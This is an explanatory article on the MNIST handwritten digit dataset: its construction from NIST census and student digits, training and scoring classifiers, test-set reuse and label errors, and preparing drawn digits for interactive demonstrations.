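# MNIST Handwritten Digits as a Setting for Teaching and Testing Interpretable and Interactive Neural Network Tools

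## The digit dataset and how it became a standard test

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey had it ready by summer 1994. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the name is short for "Modified NIST". Researchers train a program on 60,000 of the images and test it on the other 10,000. It is the first dataset many people use when they learn to build neural networks. Researchers also use it to try out tools that explain what a network does, because it needs only tiny networks and anyone can read the images.

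### From 784 pixels to ten scores

A computer stores a 28 by 28 image as a list of 784 numbers, from 0 for blank paper to 255 for solid ink. A digit classifier takes that list and outputs ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score.

The simplest way to score an image for a digit is to multiply each pixel's value by its own number, called a weight, then add up the results and a constant called the bias. Scoring all ten digits takes 7,840 weights and 10 biases, and the raw scores are called logits. The weakness of this kind of linear classifier is that a dark pixel in a given position always counts by the same amount for or against a digit, regardless of the rest of the image. Ink at the lower left, for example, may belong to a 6 or an 8 depending on the other strokes.

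A hidden layer avoids this problem. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of the pixels, as before, and passes the sum through a curved or bent function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the next layer takes weighted sums of these activations. Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear layer. A network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

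In *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared the Bell Labs methods on the new data. Their best MLP with one hidden layer had 300 hidden units and about 123,300 weights, twice the number of training images. They found it somewhat mysterious that a network with so many weights did well on digits outside its training set. They conjectured that training passes through a phase in which the weights are small and the network behaves almost like a linear classifier, and that its capacity grows only as the weights get larger.

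Most users want probabilities rather than logits, and the softmax function supplies them. If zₖ is the logit for digit k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉)).

The exponentials make every number positive, and the division makes the ten sum to one. Suppose the logit for "seven" is 5, the logit for "nine" is 4, and the other eight are 0. Softmax then gives 70% to seven, 26% to nine and about half a percent to each of the rest. Adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change these probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the logits.

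The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. The usual choice today is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct digit. In the example that is 0.35 if the image shows a seven and 1.35 if it shows a nine. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would change the average loss E, then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it:

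W ← W − ε ∂E/∂W,

where ε sets the size of the step. In 1998 LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, recommended the stochastic version, which takes a step after a single image instead of after the whole training set. On large sets with many similar examples it usually gets there considerably faster. Present practice is a compromise, with a step after each small batch. Backpropagation makes the gradient cheap to compute by working from the output layer back towards the input and reusing each layer's result for the layer before it. A low loss on the training images is of little interest in itself, so researchers judge a classifier by its test error, the share of separate test images that it gets wrong.

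An MLP has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if the 784 positions were shuffled in the same way in every image. A convolutional neural network (CNN) uses the arrangement of the pixels by sliding small filters, whose weights are learned in training, across the image. The first layer of LeNet-1, an early CNN from Bell Labs, has four filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, which gives a 24 by 24 map of where its pattern occurs. The four filters have 104 weights and biases in total, whereas a fully connected layer with as many outputs would need 1.8 million. The next step averages neighbouring values, shrinking each map to 12 by 12, so that shifting a stroke by a pixel makes little difference. A second round of filtering and averaging leaves twelve maps of 4 by 4, and a last layer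 turns these into ten scores.

### Postal digits and the first LeNet

The Bell Labs group used two other collections before it built MNIST. For the earliest, twelve friends of the researchers each wrote every digit ten times in boxes, 1,200 digits in all. LeCun and colleagues recalled that recognisers soon got more than 99% of the test digits right, and that the group dropped the collection as "too easy".

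The next dataset came from the US Postal Service and its consultants, who supplied digits clipped from handwritten zip codes. The group used these digits to develop its first CNNs. A 1988 network still had hand-designed filters in its early stages. In the 1989 network, the first LeNet, backpropagation set the filters too, and training took three days on a workstation of the time. LeNet-1, a smaller successor, had about 3,000 free parameters, a number the group chose to match the amount of postal data.

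The postal digits had several faults as a test. Software had split the zip codes into separate digits, and about 2% of the test digits came out mangled. For example, the upright of a 7, separated from its bar, looked like a 1 but was still labelled 7. Simard, Le Cun and Denker reported in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* that two members of the group labelled the test digits by hand and made 2.5% errors, against 3.3% for the group's best neural network. That left little room for measurable progress, especially since the test set held only 2,007 digits. An error rate of 3% meant about 60 mistakes, few enough for chance to affect comparisons between methods.

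The digits made a poor common standard mainly for a legal reason. The Postal Service asked the laboratory not to share them. Other researchers got the uncut zip codes instead and divided them into digits themselves, often by hand, so different laboratories did not necessarily have the same test.

### The census contest of 1992

Staff at the US Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s the Bureau enlisted NIST to help check such claims, and in 1992 the two agencies held an open contest. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) is the official account. NIST sent each entrant a training disc, Special Database 3, with characters from forms that 2,100 census field workers had filled in. It then sent a test disc, Test Data 1, with characters from forms that 500 high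 school students had filled in as a short class exercise. Twenty-six organisations returned results from more than 45 systems.

Many entrants had tested their systems on held-out training data and seen error rates below 1%. The same systems did much worse on the students' digits. The official error rates for digits ranged from 1.56% to 20.72%, with about half the systems under 5%, so the drop of about 10% that is sometimes quoted fits only the weaker half. A person who classified the first 10,000 test digits, at roughly two per second, got 1.57% wrong. The students' writing was therefore quite legible, and illegible digits don't explain most of the systems' mistakes.

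The explanation was distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Wilkinson and colleagues suggested two sources for it. Only 2,100 of 3,400 census workers had returned the form to their employer, and those who did may have written more carefully than teenagers in class. The software that split their forms into characters also failed on more characters than the software NIST used for the students, and the hardest ones may have been left off the training disc as a result. Handwriting style also differed. Sevens with a bar through the stem were far more common among the students, and when the Kodak team added barred sevens to its training data, its error fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. According to Simard and colleagues, whose own method came first among the 25 entrants that trained on NIST's digits, the overall winner avoided the problem by using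 a much larger private collection.

Those comparisons mix the effect of the data with the effect of each team's method. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, kept the method fixed, using NIST's own classifier, which labels a digit by its resemblance to stored examples. The classifier was trained on digits from 450 writers in one group, then tested on digits from blocks of 50 writers from either group.

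| Trained on | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers' digits | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students' digits | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Training a classifier on the census workers' digits and testing it on the students' quadrupled the error. A classifier trained on the students' digits did about equally well on both groups. Grother inferred that the students' digits include most of the shapes the census workers made, and some others. Both the writers and the software that cut out their digits differed between the discs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

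### How the Bell Labs group built MNIST

The mismatch was a particular problem for the Bell Labs researchers. Their methods adjusted a classifier's capacity (roughly, its number of free parameters) to the amount and complexity of the training data, which works only if the test data come from the same distribution. So Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, who had sat on the contest's organising committee, mixed digits from the two groups of writers.

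NIST had scrambled the order of the students' digits, but it had also released a floppy disk with the answers and each writer's identity. These files are still available on NIST's *LEGACY* page on the contests. The three researchers used them to sort the digits by writer again. They put the first 250 students into a new training set and the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each. Then they filled each set up to 60,000 with census workers' digits, starting from image 0 of Special Database 3 for training and image 35,000 for testing, with no writer appearing in both sets.

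The original images were pure black and white, 128 pixels on a side. The makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box without changing its proportions, and smoothing during the scaling produced the grey levels. They then computed the digit's centre of mass, giving darker pixels more weight, and placed the digit in a 28 by 28 pixel frame with this point in the middle.

*Comparison of classifier methods* (Bottou, Cortes and colleagues, 1994), the first paper to mention MNIST, described the whole process of making the dataset in two paragraphs. These proved too vague to follow when Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to rebuild the dataset from the NIST originals. They had to work out by trial and comparison how the makers had cropped, resampled and rounded. They found that a rounding error leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. The offset matters because a network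 trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test. They also found that about half the images in any run of consecutive training images probably come from a single writer, and they advise shuffling the set before training.

The test set also originally had 60,000 images, but the Bell Labs group used only the first 10,000 in its experiments and released only those. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. The two guess that the group left them out because the full set was inconveniently slow to process on the computers of the time. Students wrote the first 5,001 of the released digits, and 48 census workers wrote the other 4,999, which are neat and add little to the test error. The notes that came with the files give the opposite order, so a user who relies on them will mistake the hard half for the easy one.

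Those notes also helped spread a wrong name by calling the two sources SD-3 and SD-1, as the 1998 paper does. The census workers' digits are indeed Special Database 3, but Yadav and Bottou pointed out that the students' digits are Test Data 1. Special Database 1 is an earlier NIST release of form fields not yet split into characters.

The larger dataset also led to larger networks. LeNet-1, sized for the postal digits, was too small to make good use of 60,000 images. The group built LeNet-4, with about 17,000 free parameters, and then LeNet-5, with about 60,000, which it trained on both the original digits and shifted, rotated and skewed copies. Test error fell from 1.7% to 0.9% across these networks. Banks then used LeNet-5 to read cheques. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) give the volume as several million cheques a day in their abstract but "millions of checks per month" in their introduction.

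### Why researchers adopted it

Much of MNIST's appeal came from its matched training and test sets, which the earlier collections had lacked. Entrants in the contest had learned that a good score on held-out training data could be a poor guide to the test score. Matching the two sets removed this problem, and a change in test error reflected a change in the classifier. However, MNIST no longer tested how a classifier copes with writers unlike those it was trained on, as the contest had.

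MNIST was also easier to obtain than the earlier digit sets. NIST distributed its characters on CD-ROM, and the postal digits were not publicly available. LeCun put MNIST on a personal web page as four compressed files totalling 11.6 megabytes, free to anyone. The digits were already cut out, scaled and centred, so users could start training once they had written a short program to read the unusual file format.

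The size of MNIST mattered more in the 1990s than it does now. Its 60,000 training images take up 47 megabytes uncompressed. In 1995 LeCun and colleagues counted one method's need to keep 24 megabytes of images in memory as a drawback, and in 1998 LeNet-5 took two to three days of processor time to train. Because computers have sped up while the dataset has stayed the same, that network now trains in minutes on a laptop, and a student can repeat the training twenty times in an afternoon.

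The web page also included a table of results, so researchers could compare a new method with earlier ones. By 2012 the table listed 68 classifiers and the preprocessing used for each, with test error ranging from 12% for a linear classifier to below 0.3% for committees of CNNs. Publicly ranking methods on the same 10,000 images encourages people to tune their methods to those images. Yadav and Bottou later used the recovered digits to examine this concern.

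Finally, people can check the images by eye. The volunteer in the 1992 contest read more than 98% of the students' digits correctly with no training beyond ordinary schooling. When a classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, a reader can look at the image and judge whether the mistake is excusable. A reader can also judge an explanation that marks certain strokes as important. Few other datasets require so little expertise for these judgments. It is hard to say how much each of these advantages mattered, since they all arrived together.

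### The return of deep learning, and the tutorials

By the early 2000s many researchers had left neural networks for support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Support vector machines were easier to train than neural networks and about as accurate on digits. Networks with several hidden layers often trained badly from random starting weights. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proposed a solution in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* and tested it on MNIST. They trained three hidden layers one at a time. The first two each learned, without labels, to model the values in the layer below. The third learned to model the activations of the second layer together with the correct label, which it received as ten extra inputs. A final stage adjusted all the weights together. The network misclassified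 1.25% of the test digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine. It could also run in reverse to generate images of digits, which readers could inspect.

The margin was small, only 15 images in 10,000, and Yadav and Bottou put the uncertainty of an error rate near 1% on this test set at about 0.2 percentage points either way. LeNet-5 had also scored better eight years earlier. But Hinton, Osindero and Teh were comparing methods with no built-in knowledge of how the pixels are arranged. A deep network did best among these, which was enough to revive interest in deep networks. Their particular training method turned out to be unnecessary on digits. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.35% with a plain MLP with five hidden layers, which they trained by ordinary backpropagation on a graphics processor, using a steady supply of distorted digits.

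In 2012 a CNN won the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and after that researchers used ImageNet to prove new methods on images. By then MNIST was also being used in software tutorials. Those for Theano, a deep learning library from the University of Montreal, opened with a linear classifier and softmax on MNIST. Google's TensorFlow came out in November 2015 with a beginner's tutorial that compared MNIST to "Hello World", the one-line program that programmers traditionally write first in a new language. Keras and PyTorch, the libraries that most beginners now use, both include a function that downloads the digits and loads them in a line or two of code.

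## Training a digit classifier and judging its score

A beginner who follows one of these tutorials trains a network within minutes, and it usually classifies about 98% of the test digits correctly. How much to trust that score depends on how the beginner divided the images and how often they used the test images during development.

### Dividing, shuffling and training

MNIST comes with a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the first step is to hold out some of the 60,000 training images, commonly 10,000, for validation. The network doesn't train on these images, which are for choosing settings such as the number of hidden units, the step size and the number of passes over the data. Picking the setting with the best validation score favours settings that happen to suit those images, so the best score is on average a little too high. The test images give a fair score only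 if they had no part in the choice.

Most people draw the validation images at random, which puts digits by the same person on both sides of the split. Every writer in the test set is new to the network, so the validation error is likely to be lower than the test error. Using the last 10,000 training images for validation doesn't solve this. Yadav and Bottou found that students wrote every second digit among the first 58,100 training images, with the students' digits in random order, and that census workers wrote all the rest. The last 10,000 images therefore include about 4,050 digits by students whose writing also appears earlier in the file. The other 5,950 or so are by census workers, whose digits are easier and make up a smaller share of the test set. Splitting by writer avoids both problems. QMNIST, Yadav and Bottou's rebuilt version of the dataset, allows this because it includes a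 writer number for every digit.

The remaining images need shuffling before every pass. Otherwise about half of a typical batch comes from one or two census workers, and the next step fits the weights to their handwriting.

Pixel values also need scaling, usually from 0–255 to 0–1, in the same way for all three sets. The half-pixel offset should stay, since the test digits have it too. In *The MNIST Database*, the web page that came with the files, LeCun, Cortes and Burges noted, however, that nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines improve when digits are centred by bounding box rather than by centre of mass. They asked anyone who makes this change to report it.

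An, Lee and colleagues (2020) give a fairly typical modern training recipe in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. Each step uses a batch of 120 images, so a pass over 60,000 images takes 500 steps. The step size starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 2% with each pass. Before each use, the program rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees and shifts it by up to a fifth of its width, so the network almost never trains on exactly the same image twice. An and colleagues made 150 passes, but far fewer are enough for most purposes. LeNet-5, trained without distorted copies, reached its final test error of 0.95% after about ten passes. By the nineteenth pass, its error on the training images had fallen to 0.35%, with no further gain on the test images. A validation set shows when more passes stop helping, without any use of the test set.

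Once the settings are final, the user can retrain the network on all 60,000 training images. The user then runs it on the test set once and reports the result.

### Test errors from 12% to 0.09%

The table of results on the MNIST web page ends in 2012. The selection below adds two figures from An and colleagues.

| Year | Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Linear classifier | 12.0% |
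| 1998 | Nearest neighbours | 5.0% |
| 1998 | MLP, 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| 2003 | MLP, 800 hidden units | 1.6% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, with distorted copies | 0.8% |
| 2003 | MLP, 800 hidden units, with distorted copies | 0.7% |
| 2003 | CNN, with distorted copies | 0.4% |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 CNNs | 0.23% |
| 2020 | Nine CNNs voting, average of 1,000 random combinations | 0.19% |
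| 2020 | Nine CNNs voting, best combination found | 0.09% |

The 12% figure dates from the 1990s. A linear classifier trained with softmax and the logarithmic loss now gets about 8% of digits wrong. This makes the table useful for finding bugs. If a network with a hidden layer still gets about 8% wrong, the hidden layer is probably doing nothing.

Much of the progress came from changes other than network design. Straightening slanted digits cut the error of the 300-unit MLP from 4.7% to 1.6%, and that of nearest neighbours from 5.0% to 2.4%. The 800-unit MLP reached 1.6% without straightening. Its size can't be the main reason, since an MLP with 1,000 hidden units had an error of 4.5% in 1998. Replacing squared error with logarithmic loss probably helped. Yadav and Bottou could reproduce the 1.6% only with batches of five images or fewer, so a beginner who gets 2% with larger batches need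 not look for a mistake.

In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt called a large training set the most important practice, and enlarged theirs with distorted copies of the digits. Shifting, scaling and skewing the digits lowered their MLP's error rate from 1.6% to 1.1%. Elastic distortions, which bend the strokes a little as an unsteady hand might, lowered it to 0.7%.

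The lowest rows of the table all use several networks. Keysers (2007) compared four of the best systems of the time and found that they made different mistakes. This is why voting works. When three classifiers vote, a mistake by one does no harm as long as the other two are right.

The lowest error in widely copied lists of results, 0.09%, came from networks selected by their performance on the test images. An and colleagues trained 30 networks of each of three designs, with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Between its 50th and 150th training pass, a single network of the best design made 31 mistakes on average, typically ranging from 23 to 41. For their largest ensembles, An and colleagues kept the version of each network from the pass with the fewest test mistakes. They combined three networks of each design by vote, then combined the three results by a second vote. Random combinations of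 this kind made 19 mistakes on average. An and colleagues reached nine mistakes by combining the ten trios of each design that had done best on the test images.

They disclose all this and call the figure a best case. But they used the test images to choose the stopping point, the trios and the final combination, so 0.09% does not estimate how the ensemble would do on new digits. The 0.19% figure comes closer to such an estimate, although it also benefits from the choice of stopping point.

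### What 10,000 images can settle

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of the 10,000 test images wrong. On another 10,000 digits from similar writers, the count would be somewhat different. Yadav and Bottou use the standard formula for this uncertainty. If ν is the error rate and n the number of images, the interval is

ν ± z √(ν(1 − ν)/n),

with z about 2 for 95% confidence. For an error rate of 1% and 10,000 images, the square root comes to 0.001. The result is 1% plus or minus 0.2%, or 100 mistakes plus or minus 20. Halving the interval would take four times as many images.

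If classifier A makes 200 mistakes and classifier B makes 170, their intervals run from about 1.7% to 2.3% and from 1.4% to 2.0%. The test can still show a difference between them despite this overlap, because both classified the same images. In Yadav and Bottou's example, A makes 40 mistakes that B avoids, and B makes 10 that A avoids. The 10,000 images then divide as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
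|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 9,790 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

The 160 images that both classifiers get wrong add the same amount to each error rate. A different test set might have had 140 or 180 such images, and this accounts for much of the uncertainty in each error rate. That uncertainty cancels out when comparing the classifiers, because only the 50 images that exactly one of them gets right affect which is better. If A and B were equally good, which of them got each of these images right would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 40 heads in 50 tosses is about 1 in 84,000.

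In general, if a is the number of images that only A gets wrong and b the number that only B gets wrong, A is worse with 95% confidence when

a − b ≥ 1.7 √(a + b).

In the example the left side is 30 and the right side is 12.

Anyone who tries enough classifiers will eventually find one that looks good by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false result by the number of comparisons. Yadav and Bottou calculate that the difference between A and B would remain significant even as one of 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the interval for A's error rate widens to 2% plus or minus 0.5%, which is too wide to separate it from B. Researchers can therefore still use a heavily used test set to rank classifiers long after the error rates measured on it have become unreliable. Strictly, this simple correction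 covers only comparisons fixed in advance, whereas researchers usually decide what to try next after seeing the last score.

The formulas also treat the images as independent, which they aren't. Each student wrote about 20 of the test digits and each of the 48 census workers about 100, so one person with an odd way of writing a 4 could cause several similar mistakes. The score also depends mostly on the students' half, because the workers' digits are neat. A network with a test error of 1% may be getting close to 2% of the students' digits wrong and almost none of the workers'. Reporting the two halves separately shows the difference. If someone tests on only part of the set to save time, the first 1,000 images, all by students, will make a classifier look worse than the last 1,000.

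### The 50,000 recovered test digits

Yadav and Bottou could use the recovered digits to check whether years of tuning to the official 10,000 images had inflated scores on them. No one had tuned a method to the recovered digits, which came from the same pool as the official ones. Researchers who had collected new test sets of photographs for the same purpose couldn't rule out that the new pictures were simply harder.

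To rebuild the digits, Yadav and Bottou started from the published description and an unusual resampling routine that survived in old software descended from the Bell Labs code. Their first version behaved like MNIST in experiments, but they couldn't reliably match its images to the originals one by one. It also had one zero too many and one eight too few. They compared the lightest zero in each version and adjusted the centring and resampling until the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes agreed. They then used an algorithm to pair the two sets of 60,000 training images so as to minimise the total difference between them. The worst-matched pairs revealed remaining faults in the cropping. The extra zero was a duplicate that the makers of MNIST had noticed and removed.

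They made all these adjustments on training images, then applied the procedure to the test digits in the NIST files. In the training set, 147 images are a pixel out of position compared with the originals. Apart from such shifts, no pixel differs by more than 3 grey levels out of 255.

LeNet-5, trained on the original training set, had an error of 0.82% on the 10,000 official test images and 0.81% on the rebuilt copies of those images. Its error on the 50,000 recovered digits was 1.08%. Flaws in the rebuilding can hardly explain the increase, since LeNet-5 had almost the same error on the rebuilt copies as on the official images. Other classifiers also did worse on the recovered digits.

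| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| MLP, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| CNN from an online MNIST challenge | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a CNN designed for photographs | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11, another CNN designed for photographs | 0.37% | 0.53% |
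| Three CNNs voting, from the same challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Yadav and Bottou concluded that damage from repeated use of the test set is real but far less severe than many had feared. Some of the gap may exist because the official 10,000 images happen to be slightly easier than the rest, which would raise every classifier's score on them. The nearest-neighbour method has hardly anything to tune, yet it lost 0.24 percentage points, about as much as LeNet-5. But nearest neighbours made only 8% more mistakes on the recovered digits, while LeNet-5 made over 30% more, so tuning may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

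The classifiers ranked almost the same on both test sets, with the three voting CNNs best on each. Only two pairs in the table changed places, LeNet-5 with the single CNN from the challenge and VGG-11 with ResNet-18, and each pair had been just four images apart on the official test. Settings chosen on the official images also worked well on the recovered ones. Among MLPs with one hidden layer, 700 hidden units did best on the official images and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 scored about the same on both. This comparison does not show whether rankings also carry over to other kinds of data.

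### Wrong labels

A few of the mistakes are in the labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets for label errors. For MNIST, they used a small CNN to estimate how probable each test image's label was, using versions of it that hadn't trained on that image. This flagged 100 images, which five paid online workers each compared with clear examples of the labelled digit and of the digit the network predicted. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

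By that rule, 85 of the labels were right and 15 were wrong. In ten of the 15 cases most workers agreed with the network's alternative, in three they thought neither digit fitted, and in two they reached no majority. The error rate is therefore at least 0.15%, since the workers didn't check the other 9,900 images. This was the lowest rate of the ten datasets; ImageNet's was 5.8%.

Even this small number of disputed labels means that, near 0.1%, a lower test error no longer indicates better reading. If the workers were right about the ten correctable images, a perfect reader would disagree with the official labels on all ten and have an error of at least 0.10%. The best ensemble of An and colleagues made nine mistakes, so it must have reproduced at least one of the ten wrong labels. It also gave the official answer on at least six of the 15 disputed images.

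Northcutt and colleagues found that, on datasets larger than MNIST, large networks reproduce wrong labels more often than small ones. They compared 34 networks on the ImageNet pictures whose labels they could correct. ResNet-18 ranked last when scored against the original labels but first when scored against the corrected ones. They did not repeat this comparison on digits.

Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, looked at the training set instead. They trained a network on all the labelled images, then reviewed those whose given label it rated least probable. To test this method, they first changed 3% of the MNIST labels at random. Reviewing the most suspicious 3% of images would have caught 97% of the changes. Random changes are easy to spot, however, because few produce a plausible label. In the unaltered training set they reported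 four wrong labels, which can't affect the test score directly.

Four in 60,000 is a far lower rate than 15 in 10,000, probably in part because the two studies used different standards of proof. Müller and Markert kept the given label when in doubt, while Northcutt and colleagues dropped any label that did not get three votes. Müller and Markert also recommended re-evaluating record-setting classifiers on cleaned data when the classifiers' error rates are below the estimated rate of wrong labels, and cited MNIST as an example.

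### What a gain of five images can mean

Suppose a new method cuts the number of mistakes from 25 to 20. If it corrects five of the old mistakes and makes no new ones, that is some evidence of an improvement, because two equally good classifiers that disagreed on five images would split that way only one time in 32, the same chance as five coin tosses all coming up heads. If it corrects 15 and makes ten new ones, the evidence is very weak, because two equally good classifiers that disagreed on 25 images would favour the new one at least that much about one time in five. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only those doesn't give readers enough to judge the gain. Yadav and Bottou remark that a difference of four mistakes can be enough. Their formula allows this if all the disagreements go the same way, but the chance of four heads in a row is one in 16, which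 falls just short of 95% confidence.

Even a convincing comparison of this kind compares two trained networks rather than the methods used to train them. The same method produces a different network each time because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. A single network's count of mistakes can also change by many more than five images from one pass to another, as An and colleagues' figures show. The remedy is to train many networks with each method and compare the averages. An and colleagues trained 30 networks for each way of varying the training images. The networks made 32 mistakes on average with unaltered images, 28 with random shifts, 27 with random rotations and 24 with both. Each average is uncertain by only about one image, so the gain from using both is clear. That uncertainty accounts for the randomness of training but not for the choice of these particular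 10,000 digits. An and colleagues also kept the version of each network that made the fewest mistakes on the test set.

By these standards, the best scores have shown little measurable improvement for years. The 2012 committee made 23 mistakes and the 2020 random ensembles averaged 19, a difference well within the confidence interval for either. People may do no better, since LeCun and colleagues estimated in 1995 that human error on the test set was 0.2%, or about 20 mistakes. Wrong labels could account for much of that error.

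Classifiers with the same test error can differ in how many images they must reject to reach a lower error. LeCun and colleagues measured the share of images that had to be rejected, starting with the least certain, to bring the error on the rest down to 0.5%. Three versions of LeNet-4 with different final stages all had a test error of 1.1%, but the plain version had to reject 1.8% of the images and the other two 1.6% and 1.4%. This figure matters more than the raw error to a bank that can pass doubtful cheques to a clerk.

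## Building a demonstration that responds to a drawn digit

A network with a low test error can still misread a digit that someone draws on a screen. The makers of MNIST cropped, scaled and centred the test digits the same way as the training digits. A demonstration has to do the same to each drawing before it runs the network.

### From the canvas to ten scores

Suppose a user draws a 7 near the top left corner of a canvas 280 pixels on a side. The brush is 20 pixels wide, and the 7 is 100 pixels wide and 150 tall. The program reads the canvas as a grid of grey values. If the strokes are black on white, ink is 0 and background is 255, the reverse of MNIST, so the program has to subtract each value from 255. Otherwise, most input pixels have the maximum value, and the network tends to give the same answer for every drawing.

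The program then crops the canvas to the smallest rectangle that contains all the ink and scales that rectangle until its longer side is 20 pixels. The 7 becomes 13 pixels wide and 20 tall. Without the crop, the program would shrink the whole canvas, leaving the 7 at 10 by 15 pixels and still in the corner. Only digits of a certain size would work. A developer posting as mmmries on a programming forum noticed that a demonstration worked best with fairly small digits near the middle, then found the 20 by 20 rule on the MNIST web page. Without that rule, a drawing that fills the canvas ends up larger than any training digit.

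The program must shrink a drawing's width and height by the same factor, because stretching every drawing to a square would turn an upright 1 into a solid block. It should also average neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the drawing, which gives strokes the grey edges they have in MNIST. Keeping some pixels and dropping the rest instead can break a thin line.

Centring uses the centre of mass of the ink. If v(x, y) is the ink value in column x and row y, the horizontal position of the centre is

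x̄ = Σ x·v(x, y) / Σ v(x, y),

with both sums over all pixels. The vertical position follows in the same way. The program places this point in the middle of the 28 by 28 frame, ideally with the same half-pixel offset as the MNIST files. A 7 has more ink near the top, so it sits lower than it would if the program centred its rectangle. *CV Lab 3* (2026), a browser exercise, wrongly describes MNIST as centred by rectangle. Burges and Cortes did use that method in their first experiments with the digits, according to LeCun and colleagues, but the published files use the centre of mass.

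If a program doesn't centre the drawing, its answer can change when the user draws the same digit in a different place. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) measured how much a shift and other changes often seen in drawings affect a simple CNN. They then trained the network further on digits with the same change.

| Change to the test digits | Error after ordinary training | Error after further training |
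|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Shifted | 43.7% | 0.9% |
| Rotated | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Rescaled | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Brightened | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Skewed | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Mu and Gilmer made each change strong enough to cause mistakes, so these figures don't estimate how often a real drawing would fail. They do contradict the common belief that CNNs recognise patterns regardless of position. Imperial College London's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)*, a teaching demonstration, repeats this belief but also advises users to draw in the centre. The advice is sound because, although a CNN's filters respond to a stroke anywhere in the image, its last layers usually have separate weights for each region.

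Further training can replace some of the preparation if it covers the right changes. When Mu and Gilmer trained the CNN on 30 other kinds of distortion, its error fell to 12.6% on shifted digits but rose from 4.0% to 14.6% on rescaled digits.

Stroke width after scaling depends on how large the user draws. In the example, the scaled strokes are 2.7 pixels wide. If the 7 had been only 60 pixels tall, they would be 6.7 pixels wide, a third of its height, and the loops of an 8 that size would fill in. Small drawings would then fail even though the program rescales them. One solution is to record the path of the brush and redraw it at a fixed width after scaling. The total ink can be used to check the width. *MNIST Playground*, another browser demonstration, uses 0.1307 as the mean pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so an average digit has as much ink as about 102 fully dark pixels.

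A developer can also make the training images look more like the drawings. Nguyen did this for an app that recognises sketches of objects, such as apples. He or she redrew the training sketches from their recorded strokes in the style of the live canvas. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, though the new images were also sharper, which may account for some of the gain.

The last step before running the network is to convert the pixel values exactly as in training. If a network trained on values from 0 to 1 receives values from 0 to 255, its logits become up to 255 times larger. Softmax then turns almost any difference between them into near certainty, so the user sees one bar at 100% for every drawing. If a network trained on values from 0 to 255 receives values from 0 to 1, the user sees ten nearly equal bars.

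Many of these faults are easy to spot if the demonstration shows the 28 by 28 image that goes into the network, as *MNIST Playground* does beside its scores. *MNIST Digit Recognizer*, hosted by the University of California, San Diego, has a button that turns cropping off, so users can compare the results.

Careful preparation doesn't remove every difference between drawings and MNIST images. *Recognize Handwritten Digit 95% Accuracy* follows the rules for scaling and centring, but its developer reports somewhat less than 95% accuracy on drawings and blames the constant thickness of mouse lines. The error rate on drawings has to be measured, and *MNIST Digit Recognizer* helps by letting users label and download what they have drawn.

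### Harley's diagram and the tools before it

Most demonstrations show only the drawing and the scores. In *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Harley (2015) put a drawing pad next to a diagram of the whole network, where each unit's colour and brightness show its activation.

The tool comes with two networks, a CNN and an MLP. The CNN has 6 filters in its first hidden layer and 16 in its second, each 5 by 5. After each of these layers, the network keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values. Fully connected layers of 120, 100 and 10 units follow, and the network classifies 99% of MNIST digits correctly. The MLP has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and gets about 96% right.

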